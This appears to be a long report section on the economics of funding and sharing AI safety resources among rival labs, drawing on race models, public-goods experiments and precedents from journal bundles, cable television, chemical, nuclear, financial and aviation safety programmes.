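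A firm may pay to make its rival more attractive because a rival with stronger demand raises its prices, which lets the first firm raise its own. Suppose each firm's sales equal 10, minus its own price, plus half its rival's price. Both charge 6.67 and earn 44.4. If one firm shares information that lowers its own sales by 0.1 at any given price but adds 1 to its rival's, the rival raises its price to 7.19. The sharing firm then charges 6.75 and earns 45.5.

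If the products were less alike, so that each firm's sales rose by only a tenth of its rival's price, the same act of sharing would lower the firm's profit from 27.7 to 27.4. Gal-Or and Ghose find more generally that firms share more when their products are closer substitutes. They also find that larger firms share more, and that sharing and investment reinforce each other. They conclude that a government would still have to add incentives to reach the level of sharing that is best for society.

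This result holds only if sharing increases demand for the rival's product. If sharing reduces that demand, Gal-Or and Ghose find that neither firm shares anything in a symmetric equilibrium. They also assume that a firm doesn't lose too many customers when its rival invests in security. It is unclear whether AI labs meet either condition. If a bank hears that several labs are exchanging incident reports, it may trust all of them more, or it may just learn which lab had the incidents. The extra profit also comes partly from higher prices, so customers pay for some of the sharing.

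### Safety knowledge in a race

These models treat security failures as ordinary losses. In models of an AI race, one lab's mistake can put every lab out of business, and each lab chooses how fast to go. The cross-effect then has a second part, because a lab with better safety knowledge may use that knowledge to go faster.

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, calculates how large this response might be. In the model, three labs race from AI that can automate machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Arriving early improves a lab's chance of winning a commercial prize, but a catastrophe at any lab destroys the value of all three. In the baseline, the race takes 18 months and ends in catastrophe 75% of the time. If one rule set the same pace for all three labs to maximise their joint payoff, the race would take 69 months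 and the risk would be 6%. The 18 months and the 75% come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan treats them as illustrations, not estimates.

The closest thing in this model to a shared safety resource is an increase in how much every lab learns from a month of safety research. If labs learn a quarter more and keep to their old pace, the risk falls from 75% to 63%. But the labs respond by raising the share of their computing power used to make models more capable from 50% to 61%, and the risk falls only to 66%. Across the improvements Gan considers, faster racing cancels between 26% and 34% of the safety gain. Requiring more safety work has a similar effect. When every lab has to use 25% of its computing power for safety instead of 5%, the share going to capabilities rises to 75%, but the risk still falls to 53.6%.

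The labs speed up because they weigh each month of delay against the danger it removes. Better safety research makes a month of waiting more productive, but it also leaves less danger to remove. In the baseline, the second effect is stronger. When safety research is much less productive than in the baseline, labs race as fast as the model allows because they learn too little by waiting. So as safety research improves, it could first slow a race and then speed it up.

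The size of the effect depends on the assumptions. Gan fits the strength of commercial competition so that labs race at the assumed speed, holds their safety spending fixed, and leaves out revenue from customers during the race. Risk still falls overall in every case with better safety research, so the result isn't an argument against sharing. But it suggests that estimates of a shared test suite's benefits are too high if they assume labs won't change their pace.

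*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) uses another model and reaches a different result about speed. Two firms advance their capabilities while a safety threshold, which neither controls, rises at a steady rate. If the more advanced firm passes the threshold, both firms risk a disaster that permanently ends their profits. Each firm can race at full speed or pace itself to stay within the threshold.

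Suppose profits grow by 4% a year if both firms race, and safety advances at half the racing speed. Pacing development to match safety then lowers each firm's profit growth by 2 percentage points. Pacing together is at least as good as racing together if racing carries a constant disaster risk of at least 2% a year. If safety advances at three-quarters of the racing speed, a risk of 1% is enough. Faster safety progress therefore favours restraint in this model, because firms give up less by waiting for it.

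It doesn't guarantee restraint, though. Fudenberg and Koh find that when the risk is low, racing is an equilibrium and lasting restraint is not. At intermediate risk, either can happen, and only high risk rules out racing. Under one natural assumption about how risk grows, racing remains an equilibrium at low enough risk even when safety advances almost as fast as the firms can advance. If a firm expects its rival to race, stopping alone adds too little safety to make up for the business it would lose.

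Restraint is also harder to sustain when firms can hide new capabilities for a while, because a firm that breaks away can build a bigger lead before its rival reacts. This gives labs a reason to share test results as well as the tests themselves. In Gan's model, if every lab published its capability findings immediately and completely, none could get ahead and all would slow to the coordinated pace. Gan warns that in practice labs publish with delays and keep some research private, and that foreign rivals can read what they publish. If labs published only safety findings, they would still compete for the prize.

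Competition can also encourage investment in safety. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) looks at companies that build products on an AI provider's model and bear some of the cost when it fails. They will pay more for a safer model, so the provider has a reason to invest in safety, and competition among these companies generally increases that investment. But these companies are the provider's customers, and the paper mostly leaves competition between providers to future work.

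*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) adds limited evidence from an experiment in which people chose between safe and unsafe development. Participants who were behind chose the unsafe option more often. People in an experiment are very different from AI companies, but if labs behave similarly, excluding a lagging lab from a test suite could be especially risky.

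### Why labs keep safety research to themselves

Labs already decide how much of their safety research to share. *On closed-door AI safety research*, a blog post based on published accounts and conversations with current and former lab staff, gives reasons they might withhold some of it. The post presents these reasons much more tentatively than its claim that labs do keep some safety research internal.

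One possible reason for withholding a safety method is commercial advantage. A lab can sell reliability to business customers, and it loses that selling point if rivals copy its methods. It may also want to be ready before its rivals if governments tighten the rules. These are the negative cross-effects described above. The main argument against withholding is that a rival may release a dangerous model that the method would have made safer, and everyone would share the damage. Customers won't necessarily correct this problem. They have good reason to pay for a model that doesn't delete their files, but a catastrophe would affect them whichever lab they bought from.

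Dual use is a better reason to keep some findings secret. A working method for getting round a model's safeguards could help criminals, and research on how models work internally could help rivals build stronger ones. The post accepts that labs should withhold some of this, but a lab could also cite dual use as an excuse while exploiting the finding itself. Safety research is often hard to separate from capabilities research. Researchers developed training on human feedback to make models do what people want, but it also made chatbots commercially successful, which paid for more capabilities research.

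Reputation can give a lab reason to publish safety research or to withhold it. A lab that publishes a problem without a solution may attract bad press, and one that publishes a solution it finds too expensive to use may be asked why it doesn't use it. But publishing good work builds a reputation for safety, and if a lab waits too long, someone else may publish the same result first.

Writing a paper takes time, and small engineering improvements may not seem worth one. The post suggests that such mundane reasons probably account for most of the work that labs don't publish.

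Accounts from inside the labs are mixed. Calvin French-Owen, a former OpenAI employee, wrote in July 2025 that most of the company's safety work went unpublished. Leo Gao, an OpenAI researcher, said that most of its research relevant to existential risk was published, while Steven Adler, another former employee, recalled resistance to publishing such work. The *Financial Times* reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind had introduced a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI. Two Anthropic researchers said that decisions there weighed the value of publishing against its drawbacks. These are individual recollections from 2025 or earlier, and all three companies have also published substantial safety research.

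Secrecy also leads to duplicated work, and outside researchers have to guess what the labs already know. *On closed-door AI safety research* also considers possible benefits of secrecy. If labs can't copy each other's safety work, each has to build its own team. That team may understand the methods better, and funding it leaves less money for capabilities. This resembles Gan's model, where labs use better safety knowledge partly to go faster. But slowing a race through secrecy is expensive, because each lab has to pay for the same research.

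Insurance might give rival labs a reason to share safety research. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that labs probably do too little exploratory safety research because it has high upfront costs and much of the benefit goes to others. If the law required labs to insure one another through a jointly owned insurer, they would in effect have to join a common safety research venture. Each lab would then help pay for its rivals' accidents, so it would have a reason to want them to have its best safety methods. Because membership would be compulsory, no lab could stay out and still benefit from safer rivals.

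## Laboratory experiments on exclusion and on funding several goods

The theory assumes that every participant works out its best move and makes it. Economists have tested parts of the theory by paying volunteers to play the games. In the two studies with the fullest results, the volunteers were students who played for small sums and weren't competing for customers. These experiments are therefore better evidence about whether a rule works as intended than about what AI companies would do.

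### Shutting out the lowest contributor

In *Excludability*, Croson, Fatas and colleagues (2015) had 272 economics students at the University of Valencia play in fixed groups of four for ten rounds, then for ten more that the students had not expected. In each round, every student divided some money between themselves and a group project. They kept their own share and also received twice the project's output.

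The output was the group's average contribution in one version, the lowest contribution in another, and the highest in a third. In the average version, each of the four members received 50 cents for every euro contributed. A student who cared only about money would therefore give nothing, even though all four would double their money if they all gave everything.

Some groups played with the project open to everyone. In others, whoever gave least got nothing from the project, unless all four members gave the same amount. In some of these groups, the excluded person's share went to the other members. Each cell in the table gives the average contribution as a percentage of the money available, and roughly what each person earned per 10 euros they started with, calculated from the paper's averages and payoff formula.

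| Output depends on | Open to everyone | Lowest contributor shut out | Shut out, and share passed on | Highest possible earnings with open access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average contribution | 31%, 13 | 88%, 17 | 97%, 20 | 20 |
| Lowest contribution | 22%, 10 | 44%, 10 | 77%, 14 | 20 |
| Highest contribution | 35%, 22 | 99%, 20 | 94%, 21 | 27.5 |

In the average version, exclusion nearly tripled contributions. By the last round, groups without exclusion were giving 10% of their money and groups with it were giving 97%. Standard theory didn't guarantee this result, since any equal contribution is an equilibrium under the exclusion rule. Even zero is an equilibrium, because nobody gains by being the only one to give.

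Exclusion also wasted some of the extra money. If the students had given 88% and all of them had still used the project, they would have earned 18.8 each, but they earned about 16.6. Passing on the excluded person's share avoided this waste, but that isn't possible with a non-rival resource such as a test suite.

When output depended on the lowest contribution, exclusion alone didn't raise earnings. The lowest contributor still determined what everyone else received, even after being excluded, so some of the top contributors soon gave less.

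When output depended on the highest contribution, one full contribution was enough for the whole group. But with exclusion almost everyone contributed everything, and earnings fell from about 22 to 20. Croson and colleagues nevertheless report that efficiency rose from 81% to 86%, apparently because they compare each condition with its own maximum, which exclusion lowers. The highest-contribution version is the closest to labs that each build their own tests, since one excellent suite can serve them all. If each lab had to contribute a suite to keep access to the others', four labs might build four suites when they needed only one. Fees avoid this problem because several labs can fund the same suite.

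The students all got the same return from the project and knew it, so nobody had a valuation to hide. The rule also ranked people instead of charging them a price, so a generous member could lose access by giving slightly less than the others. A lab could refuse to join because of that risk, but the students could not.

Angelovski, Neugebauer and Servatka tested a milder rule that gave better access to people who contributed more. The median contribution stayed at the full amount available throughout the game. When the experimenters assigned ranks at random instead, contributions were significantly lower and fell over time. This is some support for selling early access, or a fuller version of a resource, to labs that pay more.

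### A minimum payment for access

In *An Experimental Investigation of Excludable Public Goods*, Swope (2002) tested a rule closer to a membership fee, under which anyone who gave less than a set minimum got nothing from the good. Contributions rose in most cases, but participants weren't always better off overall. When they failed to coordinate, both contributions and welfare could fall.

The average version of the Valencia game can show how this happens. Suppose four people have 10 units each, and each unit contributed pays half a unit to everyone with access. If access is open and all four give 3, each ends up with 13, for a total of 52. If the organiser instead sets a minimum contribution of 5 for access, and three people pay it while the fourth gives nothing, contributions rise from 12 to 15. But the three payers end up with 12.5 each and the fourth with 10, so the total falls to 47.5.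 Letting the fourth person in would have added 7.5 without leaving the other three with any less.

The fourth person may have refused only because they expected the others to refuse. With a minimum of 5, someone who pays alone loses 2.5, someone who pays with one other person breaks even, and all four gain 5 if everybody pays. Everyone paying and nobody paying are therefore both equilibria. Swope found that the results depended on the size of the minimum and on how much the good returned. An organiser who sets the fee too high could lose labs that would have given something without a fee.

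### When people know only their own valuations

Hidden valuations cause most of the trouble in the theory. *An experimental comparison of collective choice procedures for excludable public goods* (Gailmard and Palfrey, 2005) included them in its experiment. The 66 students, mostly from Pasadena City College, played in groups of three that changed every round. The good cost 102 units of play money. Each student privately rolled a die that set their valuation of the good at 29, 45 or 90, with equal chances. Every session used two payment rules, for ten rounds each.

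One rule was serial cost sharing, where each student offered to pay half the cost, a third of it or nothing, and anyone who didn't pay had no access. Under the other two rules, students submitted bids, and if the bids covered the cost, everyone got access, even students who had bid zero. These two rules differed only in what happened to any excess money, which the organiser returned in proportion to the bids under proportional refunds and kept under the no-refund rule.

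| Rule | Share of the possible benefit predicted by theory | Share achieved | Correct decisions on whether to build |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional refunds | 95% in the best equilibrium | 84% | 65% |
| No refunds | 89% in the best equilibrium | 69%, counting the excess as a benefit | 47.5% |
| Serial cost sharing | 62% | 68% | 52% |

In theory, the best scheme that satisfies all three constraints could have captured 99.8% of the possible benefit. It would build in every worthwhile case except when the valuations were 29, 29 and 45, where the gain is only 1. But it would need a separate payment for every combination of reports. Proportional refunds came fairly close with a much simpler rule, even though they give people a reason to bid less than their valuations.

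Serial cost sharing did encourage honesty. About 85% of the students' offers were honest, whatever their valuation. But because those who paid had to split the cost equally, the group could fail to fund a good worth more than it cost. When the valuations were 29, 45 and 90, the good was worth 164 to the group and cost 102, but the student with the lowest valuation would not pay a third of the cost (34), the middle one would not pay half (51), and the highest would not pay all of it. Serial cost sharing captured 19% of the possible benefit in these cases, and even that depended on dishonest offers. Proportional refunds captured 60%, because students with high valuations could pay more than the others.

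Equal shares worked well when the students valued the good equally. Groups in which everyone valued it at 45 built it in all six attempts under serial cost sharing, in nine of 13 under proportional refunds, and in none of seven without refunds.

Students tended to bid less than the good was worth to them, but few tried to free ride completely. Under proportional refunds, the median bid was 22 for a valuation of 29, 35 for a valuation of 45 and 55 for a valuation of 90, and fewer than 5% of bids at any valuation were zero. Students with the highest valuation held back the most, which could stop a worthwhile project from being funded. For example, at these medians, two students with the lowest valuation and one with the highest would bid a total of 99 for a good that costs 102 and is worth 148 to them.

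Some of the success under proportional refunds came from overbidding. About 8% of bids exceeded the bidder's own valuation, which a person who cares only about average winnings should never do. Gailmard and Palfrey suggest that risk aversion explains part of the unusually high bidding. They found that students bid less if they had already played the no-refund version. Companies with experience of such schemes, and with a finance department checking the bids, might also bid less.

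For an industry with a few leading labs, the experiment supports flexible contributions over equal shares. This fits the theoretical result that, with three labs, the best scheme gives access to every lab that joins. But the experiment tested only one set of valuations and one group size. Gailmard and Palfrey expect serial cost sharing to do better than proportional refunds in large enough groups, and they suggest that a bidding rule with a minimum bid for access might beat both. They also cite an experiment by Croson and Marks (1999) in which hiding valuations did not significantly change how often groups funded an open good. Experiments with known valuations may therefore be more informative than the theory implies.

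Hidden information can also reduce contributions when nobody wants to free ride. In Cox's *Cursed Beliefs with Common-Value Public Goods*, each participant has some evidence about how valuable an excludable good is to everyone. Suppose lab A's evidence suggests that a test suite is worth 3.5 on average, and A's share of the cost is 4. Lab B will pay only if its own evidence is strong, in which case the suite is worth 5 to A. If the suite is built and paid for only when both labs agree, A should agree, because it will pay only when the suite is worth 5. Cox found that people gave less than the equilibrium amount, as they would if they overlooked what others' willingness to pay implies about the good's value. Labs could reduce the problem by sharing their evidence before deciding what to pay.

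### Groups that choose their members

In the experiments described so far, the researchers decided who was in each group. *Coming and going* (Ahn, Isaac and Salmon, 2009) let people form groups under three rules, including free movement and a rule that restricted entry. For a given group size, people contributed more when entry was restricted. Groups also came closer to the best size, and some participants earned more on average. The earlier *Endogenous Group Formation* (Ahn, Isaac and Salmon, 2008) also found that entry and exit rules significantly affected what individuals did and how groups performed.

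The good in the 2009 experiment became more crowded as more people used it, so existing members had a reason to keep newcomers out. That is a reasonable model of red-teamers' hours, since adding a lab makes the others wait longer. But it could be misleading for a test suite, where another paying member lowers everyone's share of the fixed cost.

*Endogenous Group Formation and Public Goods Provision* is closer to the test-suite case, because each contribution became more valuable as the group grew. Nine people started in three groups of three, played for three periods and saw what each person had contributed. They then voted on who could belong to which group, and people who were voted out could sometimes return. Contributions were high, but groups were less stable when the experimenters capped the gains from growing. If labs beyond the fifth bring no further savings, the existing members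 may be less interested in keeping or readmitting a difficult partner.

### Several goods at once

Most experiments with several goods study voluntary contributions, where people can use what others fund. In *Two are better than one!*, Bernasconi, Corazzini and colleagues (2009) found that people gave more in total when the experimenters split one public good into two identical ones. Each unit of money produced the same benefit in either good, so the split gave nobody a new financial reason to contribute. Perhaps people like to give something to each cause on a list.

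This result is compatible with the case for bundling, even though two separate goods raised more than one combined good. Fang and Norman's theorem is about selling access, and nobody in this experiment could lose access by refusing to pay. The two goods were also identical, so people had no reason to value one more than the other. Their valuations were therefore perfectly correlated, and the theory predicts no gain from bundling in that case.

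The result is more relevant to how a fund asks for voluntary contributions. A fund open to everyone might raise more if it let labs give separately to biology tests and incident reports than if it asked for one general contribution. That would also fit the theory of Ghosh and colleagues, in which pooling can reduce contributions when labs want different things.

Adding or improving a good doesn't always bring in new money. *Multilevel Public Goods Game*, by Catola, D'Alessandro and colleagues, reports an online experiment in which people could contribute to a local group or to a larger global one. As the return on the global good rose, people gave more to it and less to the local one, but there was no evidence that total contributions rose. An AI lab might similarly pay for a better shared test suite by cutting its contribution to a smaller joint project.

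Splitting money among projects is riskiest when a project needs a minimum amount to be useful. Corazzini, Cotton and Valbonesi (2013), in *Too many charities*, compared a single project with a set of projects that the group couldn't afford to fund in full. Having several projects made coordination harder and discouraged contributions. It also reduced the chance that the group would fund any project, unless one project stood out.

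Suppose four people each have 6 to give and a project costs 24. If there is only one project, they can fund it by each giving all 6. If there are two equally good projects and each person picks one at random, all four will pick the same one only one time in eight. With four projects, the chance falls to one in 64. If they instead divide the money equally among the projects, none gets enough.

In *Salience, Coordination and Cooperation in Contributing to Threshold Public Goods*, Corazzini, Cotton and Valbonesi (2012) found that adding several projects that are more efficient may leave people no better off, while adding several less efficient ones didn't change coordination or contributions. People can presumably ignore the worse projects and still agree on the best one. In a later version, Corazzini and the same co-authors (2014) suggest that crowdfunding sites should help donors compare projects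 and identify the most promising.

Whether to split an appeal therefore depends on what partial funding can buy. Half the budget for an incident database may still pay for half the investigations, so listing its parts separately does little harm. But if a wet-lab trial would produce no usable result on half its budget, labs need to agree on one trial or put all the trials into one package with a single target. The package could help by giving every lab the same thing to fund, a benefit that isn't part of Fang and Norman's argument.

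Cooperation may also depend on who benefits. *Equality and efficiency shape cooperation in multiple-public-goods provision problems* reports five experiments, with 900 participants in total, that offered people two goods differing in how much they returned and how equally. People cooperated more on the good with higher returns and on the one that benefited everyone equally. Madies, Masclet and Tisserand (2025) had French and German speakers in a bilingual part of Switzerland contribute to local goods and a global one, and they report a negative effect from mixing the two language groups. AI labs differ in size and in what they would gain from a shared suite, so they may find it harder to cooperate than a group of similar students would.

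### How to test bundling directly

A direct test of the bundling theorem needs hidden valuations, at least two goods and the power to exclude people who don't pay. It also needs fairly large groups. In the earlier examples with three and ten labs, linking two tests raised the probability of provision only slightly, and such small differences would be hard to detect in an ordinary experiment.

Researchers could use groups of 20 and give each person a private valuation of 5 or 2 for each of two goods, with equal chances. Each good costs 52, or 2.6 per person. In some groups, people can buy the goods separately for just under 5 each. In others, they can buy only the pair, for just under 7, or just under 10 if each person values the two goods equally. Only buyers receive the goods, and they get their money back if sales don't cover the cost.

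The main treatment would vary how each person's two valuations are related. They could be opposite (anyone who values one good at 5 values the other at 2), unrelated, or identical. The table shows how often each good should get built if everyone who would gain by buying does so.

| Each person's two valuations | Sold separately | Sold only as a pair |
|---|---|---|
| Opposite | 41% | 100% |
| Unrelated | 41% | 62% |
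| Identical | 41% | 41% |

If the theory is right, the package's advantage should shrink from the top row to the bottom. With opposite valuations, the group would still build both goods 93% of the time if 15% of people wrongly refused the package, which roughly matches the rate of dishonest offers in Gailmard and Palfrey's experiment. About ten groups for each way of selling should be enough to detect the package's advantage in that case. Detecting the gap between 41% and 62% would take about 85 groups for each, or 1,700 people for each if everyone played only once.

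Other groups should play with the same goods and valuations, but with voluntary contributions and access for everyone. Comparing one joint appeal with two separate ones would show whether the effect Bernasconi and colleagues found holds when people value the goods differently. The researchers should also record who gets access and how much each person gains, because a package could fund both goods but leave more people without access to a good they value.

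Researchers could run many rounds cheaply with language-model agents to find confusing instructions or badly chosen prices before paying people to take part. But the agents' choices would be weak evidence about how companies would choose, partly because the theory may have been in the models' training data. Repeating the experiment with people who buy software or research services for a living would be more useful, since their work is closer to the decision a lab would face.

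## The record of other industries

The closest parallels to shared safety resources are industries whose companies share inspections, warnings or accident reports. Their history shows what has persuaded companies to contribute. The markets for university library bundles and cable television have little to do with safety, but they show how sellers price a package and who gains from it. University librarians also spend far more on bundles of information than students do in an experiment.

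### What universities pay for journals

Large publishers sell online access to all their academic journals in one package, called a "big deal". Journals are a standard example of an excludable public good, and online publishing has cut the cost of serving another subscriber to almost nothing, as *The Oligopoly of Academic Publishers in the Digital Era* explains.

For years, publishers insisted on confidentiality clauses that stopped libraries from saying what they paid for journal bundles (LSE Impact Blog, 2014). For *Evaluating big deal journal bundles* (2014), Bergstrom, Courant and McAfee obtained contracts through public-records requests. Elsevier, a large commercial publisher, went to court in Washington state, claiming that its prices were trade secrets, and contested another request in Texas. It lost both times (The Taper, *Weekend Big Deal Longread for Friday, Sept. 13, 2019*, 2019).

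The table gives average prices from around 2009. The price per citation is the cost of a package divided by the citations its journals receive in a year.

| Type of university | Elsevier's package | Elsevier, per citation | Non-profit publishers, per citation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most research-intensive | $1,208,012 | $2.25 | $1.01 |
| Less research-intensive | $356,690 | $0.71 | $0.93 |
| Mainly teaching, up to master's level | $72,531 | $0.14 | $0.70 |

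The top research universities paid Elsevier more than twice as much per citation as non-profit publishers charged. Master's universities paid Elsevier a fifth as much. Many non-profit publishers charge every university the same price, and the rest vary their prices much less than Elsevier does. Buying every non-profit package in the sample would have cost an average master's university about $412,000, or 79% of its journal budget, while Elsevier's package cost about 13%.

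Elsevier's prices resemble the best voluntary scheme for a single resource. A non-profit that charges every lab the same fee for a test suite, perhaps because that seems fair, could shut out the small ones.

Elsevier didn't need universities to report their valuations honestly, because its prices closely tracked how much research they did. Bergstrom and colleagues found that each extra PhD a university awarded was associated with a price about $2,290 higher for the package, while student numbers made no detectable difference. Their statistical analysis accounts for 95% of the variation in Elsevier's prices, although a few huge contracts, such as the University of California's $8.8 million deal for its ten campuses, probably improve the fit.

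Similar universities could still pay very different amounts. The University of Colorado paid $1,725,023 and the University of Tennessee $579,815, although they had about the same number of students and awarded 285 and 230 PhDs. The University of Alaska in Fairbanks paid more than five times as much as the University of Alabama in Huntsville, which was almost identical in size. These differences may partly reflect what each library had been spending on printed journals, since publishers often based their first package prices on that. Some libraries may also have bargained harder. Secrecy helped the publishers because a library couldn't point to a cheaper deal elsewhere.

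The packages gave universities many more journals for their money. *Evaluating big deal journal bundles* describes package prices as significantly lower than the sum of the separate prices. In *Is It Such a Big Deal?*, Shu, Mongeon and colleagues found that library collections grew almost fivefold between 1986 and 2011 and that the average price per journal fell. But researchers cited only a fraction of the journals, and the study concludes that libraries got less value for their money.

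The publishers seem to have kept much of the gain from research universities, as Bakos and Brynjolfsson's theory of large bundles predicts. These figures cover prices but not costs, so how much the publishers kept is unclear. The figures are good evidence about access and who gains, but they don't show that bundling got any journal published. Many journals are older than the packages, and non-profit publishers supply plenty of heavily cited ones at lower prices.

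### What happens when a cable package is split up

In *The Welfare Effects of Bundling in Multichannel Television Markets*, Crawford and Yurukoglu (2012) studied what would happen if the law made American television distributors sell every channel separately. Households were spending more than $50 billion a year on subscription television at the time. Canada, Hong Kong and India had tried versions of this rule, but the details of their rules made it hard to draw general lessons, so they built a model from data on what people watched, which packages they bought and what distributors paid for channels. They used it to estimate how much households would pay for each of about 50 channels and how the channels' owners would bargain with distributors such as Comcast.

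| Effect of selling channels separately | If channels' fees stay the same | If owners renegotiate their fees |
|---|---|---|
| Fees that distributors pay for channels | No change | Up 103% |
| Consumers' net benefit | Up 19.2% | Up 0.2% |
| Industry profits | Down 12.7% | Up 4.8% |
| Total benefit | Up 4.1% | Up 2.4% |

On these estimates, households would gain a lot from splitting the package if fees stayed the same, but the channels' owners would raise their fees, which would remove nearly all of that gain.

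The earlier example of buyers with opposite tastes helps explain the higher fees. A distributor charges 3.5 per channel when it sells the pair to everyone, but 5 when it sells each channel only to its fans. If the owner gets half the retail price, its fee per subscriber rises from 1.75 to 2.5. Bundling can also raise fees, because an owner who raises one channel's fee drives away some customers of all the other channels in the package but bears only part of that loss. Selling channels separately removes this incentive, but Crawford and Yurukoglu find that fees still rise considerably on average.

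These simulated results depend heavily on the bargaining over fees. If fees rose by only half as much, consumers would gain 18.5%. If they rose by twice as much, consumers would lose 27.6%. Under Crawford and Yurukoglu's other assumptions, the effect on consumers ranged from a loss of 5.4% to a gain of 0.2%, before any cost of making the change. Splitting the package into themes did worse than selling single channels. Consumers lost 22% because fees still rose and households still couldn't choose only the channels they wanted.

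The theory of bundling assumes that the cost of each resource does not depend on how it is sold. But the organiser of a package of AI tests may have to buy them from several outside specialists, who could renegotiate if the organiser later sold the tests one by one. Paying the specialists a flat sum, instead of a fee for each lab that uses their tests, would avoid much of this problem.

Crawford and Yurukoglu also take the existing channels as given, so their results don't show which channels would close under separate sale, or which would never have started. Fang and Norman's theorem is about that question, so the cable television evidence doesn't test it either.

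### Responsible Care and the cost of a shared reputation

An accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in the 1980s, and favourable opinion of the chemical industry in the United States fell from 30% to 14% over the decade. Polls suggested that most people didn't distinguish one chemical company from another. The president of the Canadian industry's association complained that after a mistake by a single paint company, "we will all be tarred by the same brush", a remark that appears in Kernaghan Webb's collection *Voluntary Codes*.

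In 1989 the main US chemical trade association launched Responsible Care, a programme of six codes containing more than 100 management practices. Members pay for it through their dues and their own spending on following the codes. The association made the programme a condition of membership, so a company that wanted its other services had to sign up. This is a weak form of pure bundling because, as Nash points out, companies can enjoy many of a trade association's benefits, such as the results of its lobbying, without joining. Non-members also share in any improvement in the industry's reputation.

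Members set their own targets and assessed their own progress. One board member called the association's approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel a company that persistently ignored the codes, but it never did so in the programme's first decade.

*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) tested whether this worked, using the toxic emissions reports that American factories must file with the government. The data covered 3,606 facilities and about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. King and Lenox weighted each chemical by its toxicity, then compared each factory's emissions with the level expected for its size and industry. About 130 of the companies were members in 1990, and 160 by 1996.

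Large companies, well-known companies and those with dirtier factories were more likely to be members. Members then reduced their emissions more slowly than non-members, relative to others in the same line of business. When King and Lenox used a method that allows for lasting differences between companies, this gap was no longer statistically significant. But that method estimates the effect of membership only from companies that joined or left during the period, and few did.

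Emissions across the industry fell by almost half over the period. Non-members improved faster after Responsible Care began, while members kept to roughly their old rate. King and Lenox suggest that non-members may have sped up because the programme drew public attention to them. They also warn that members may have reported their emissions more carefully, which would make them look dirtier at the start. The study gives good reason to doubt that the programme sped up its members' improvement, though little reason to think it made them worse.

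*Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (Duke Chronicle, 2002) reports the industry's reply that it had replaced the old codes with a new management system and added a mandatory security programme with outside verification. Lenox credited the industry's overall improvement mainly to public pressure and more efficient production.

A similar programme for AI labs could also attract the wrong members, because a lab with weak safety work has more to gain from a badge than a lab with a strong record. Economists call this adverse selection, and *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* (Lenox, 2004) discusses it alongside free riding. If the joint body only checks that its members have paid and filled in a form, the badge will be weak evidence that their models are safe.

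### INPO and the regulator in the background

The American nuclear industry set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, a few months after the accident at Three Mile Island. Every company that runs a commercial nuclear plant in the United States belongs to INPO and pays dues to fund it. In return, members get regular inspections by teams that include people from other operators, reports on equipment failures and near-misses, and help with training. INPO doesn't publish its ratings of plants, but it tells the industry's chief executives how their plants compare.

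Joseph Rees, who wrote a 1994 book about INPO, judged the institute highly successful in reducing the risk of accidents. Unplanned shutdowns also became much rarer over INPO's first two decades. But the government also tightened its rules after Three Mile Island, and operators were gaining experience anyway. Because every operator belongs to INPO, there are no non-members to compare them with.

King and Lenox identify three advantages INPO had over Responsible Care: it had fewer companies to deal with, regulation limited economic competition between them, and it had the backing of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which can close a plant. INPO had twice shown the commission its assessment of a plant, and in one of those cases the commission ordered a shutdown. An operator that ignored INPO therefore risked being shut down, as well as losing access to its reports.

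Operators also share the cost of accidents. Under federal law, if damage to the public exceeds the insurance on the plant that caused it, the owners of all the other reactors must contribute. The mutual company that insures the plants themselves takes INPO's ratings into account. These arrangements give each operator a direct financial interest in how well the others run their plants, much as the compulsory mutual insurer that some researchers have proposed would do for AI labs.

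### FS-ISAC and members-only warnings

Banks, insurers and other financial companies exchange warnings about cyberattacks through the Financial Services Information Sharing and Analysis Center, or FS-ISAC. It started in 1999 as one of the industry centres that the US government encouraged. It is a non-profit funded mainly by members' dues, which are higher for larger firms. Members get alerts, analysis, exercises and contact with one another's security teams, and they can report anonymously. Non-members can't use the members' system, although some warnings reach them through public alerts or government agencies.

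Of the safety cases here, this one looks most like an excludable good sold as a bundle. It has lasted for more than 25 years, so its members presumably think it is worth the dues. But paying dues doesn't oblige a member to report anything, so members can still free ride in the way Gordon, Loeb and Lucyshyn's model predicts.

It is hard to tell whether membership prevents attacks. Large banks attract more attackers and also spend more on defence, so a simple comparison between members and non-members would be misleading. Fees and exclusion also haven't been the only reasons to join. In 2014 US bank regulators recommended that financial institutions of every size take part. Federal law also makes it easier for companies to share information about threats with one another and the government, but Congress extended the law only until 30 September 2026, according to Legis1, which expected another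 fight over its renewal.

### Aviation pays for reports with protection

A pilot who almost lands on the wrong runway knows something useful to every airline but has a reason to keep quiet. In 1975 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, started a programme to collect reports of such mistakes. Pilots were wary of confessing to the agency that could punish them, so NASA took over collecting the reports in 1976. The FAA still pays for the programme.

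The Aviation Safety Reporting System offers leniency in exchange for reports. Someone who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can usually avoid a penalty if the violation didn't involve a crime or an accident. NASA removes names from the reports before adding them to a public database. Pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and cabin crew have filed well over a million reports.

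Anyone can read the reports for free. The people who contribute them are rewarded with waived penalties, which deals with the problem that FS-ISAC's dues leave open. A regulator can offer this reward because it has the power to impose the penalties. A private club of AI labs couldn't offer the same protection.

American airlines also pool data from their flight recorders and internal safety reports in a separate programme, which the regulator sponsors and the non-profit MITRE runs. An airline must contribute its own data to compare itself with the industry average, and it can't see a named rival's figures. Flying has become much safer over the decades in which these programmes have operated, but better aircraft, training and air traffic control all contributed, so the safety record doesn't show how much of the improvement, if any, came from the programmes. The number of reports doesn't show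 this either, since it may rise because flying is more dangerous or because people trust the system more.

### One payer and a free catalogue

MITRE also runs the catalogue of Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures, or CVE. Since 1999 the catalogue has given each publicly known software flaw a standard number, which lets security teams match a warning to the right flaw. Anyone can use it for free, and the US government pays for it through the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, or CISA.

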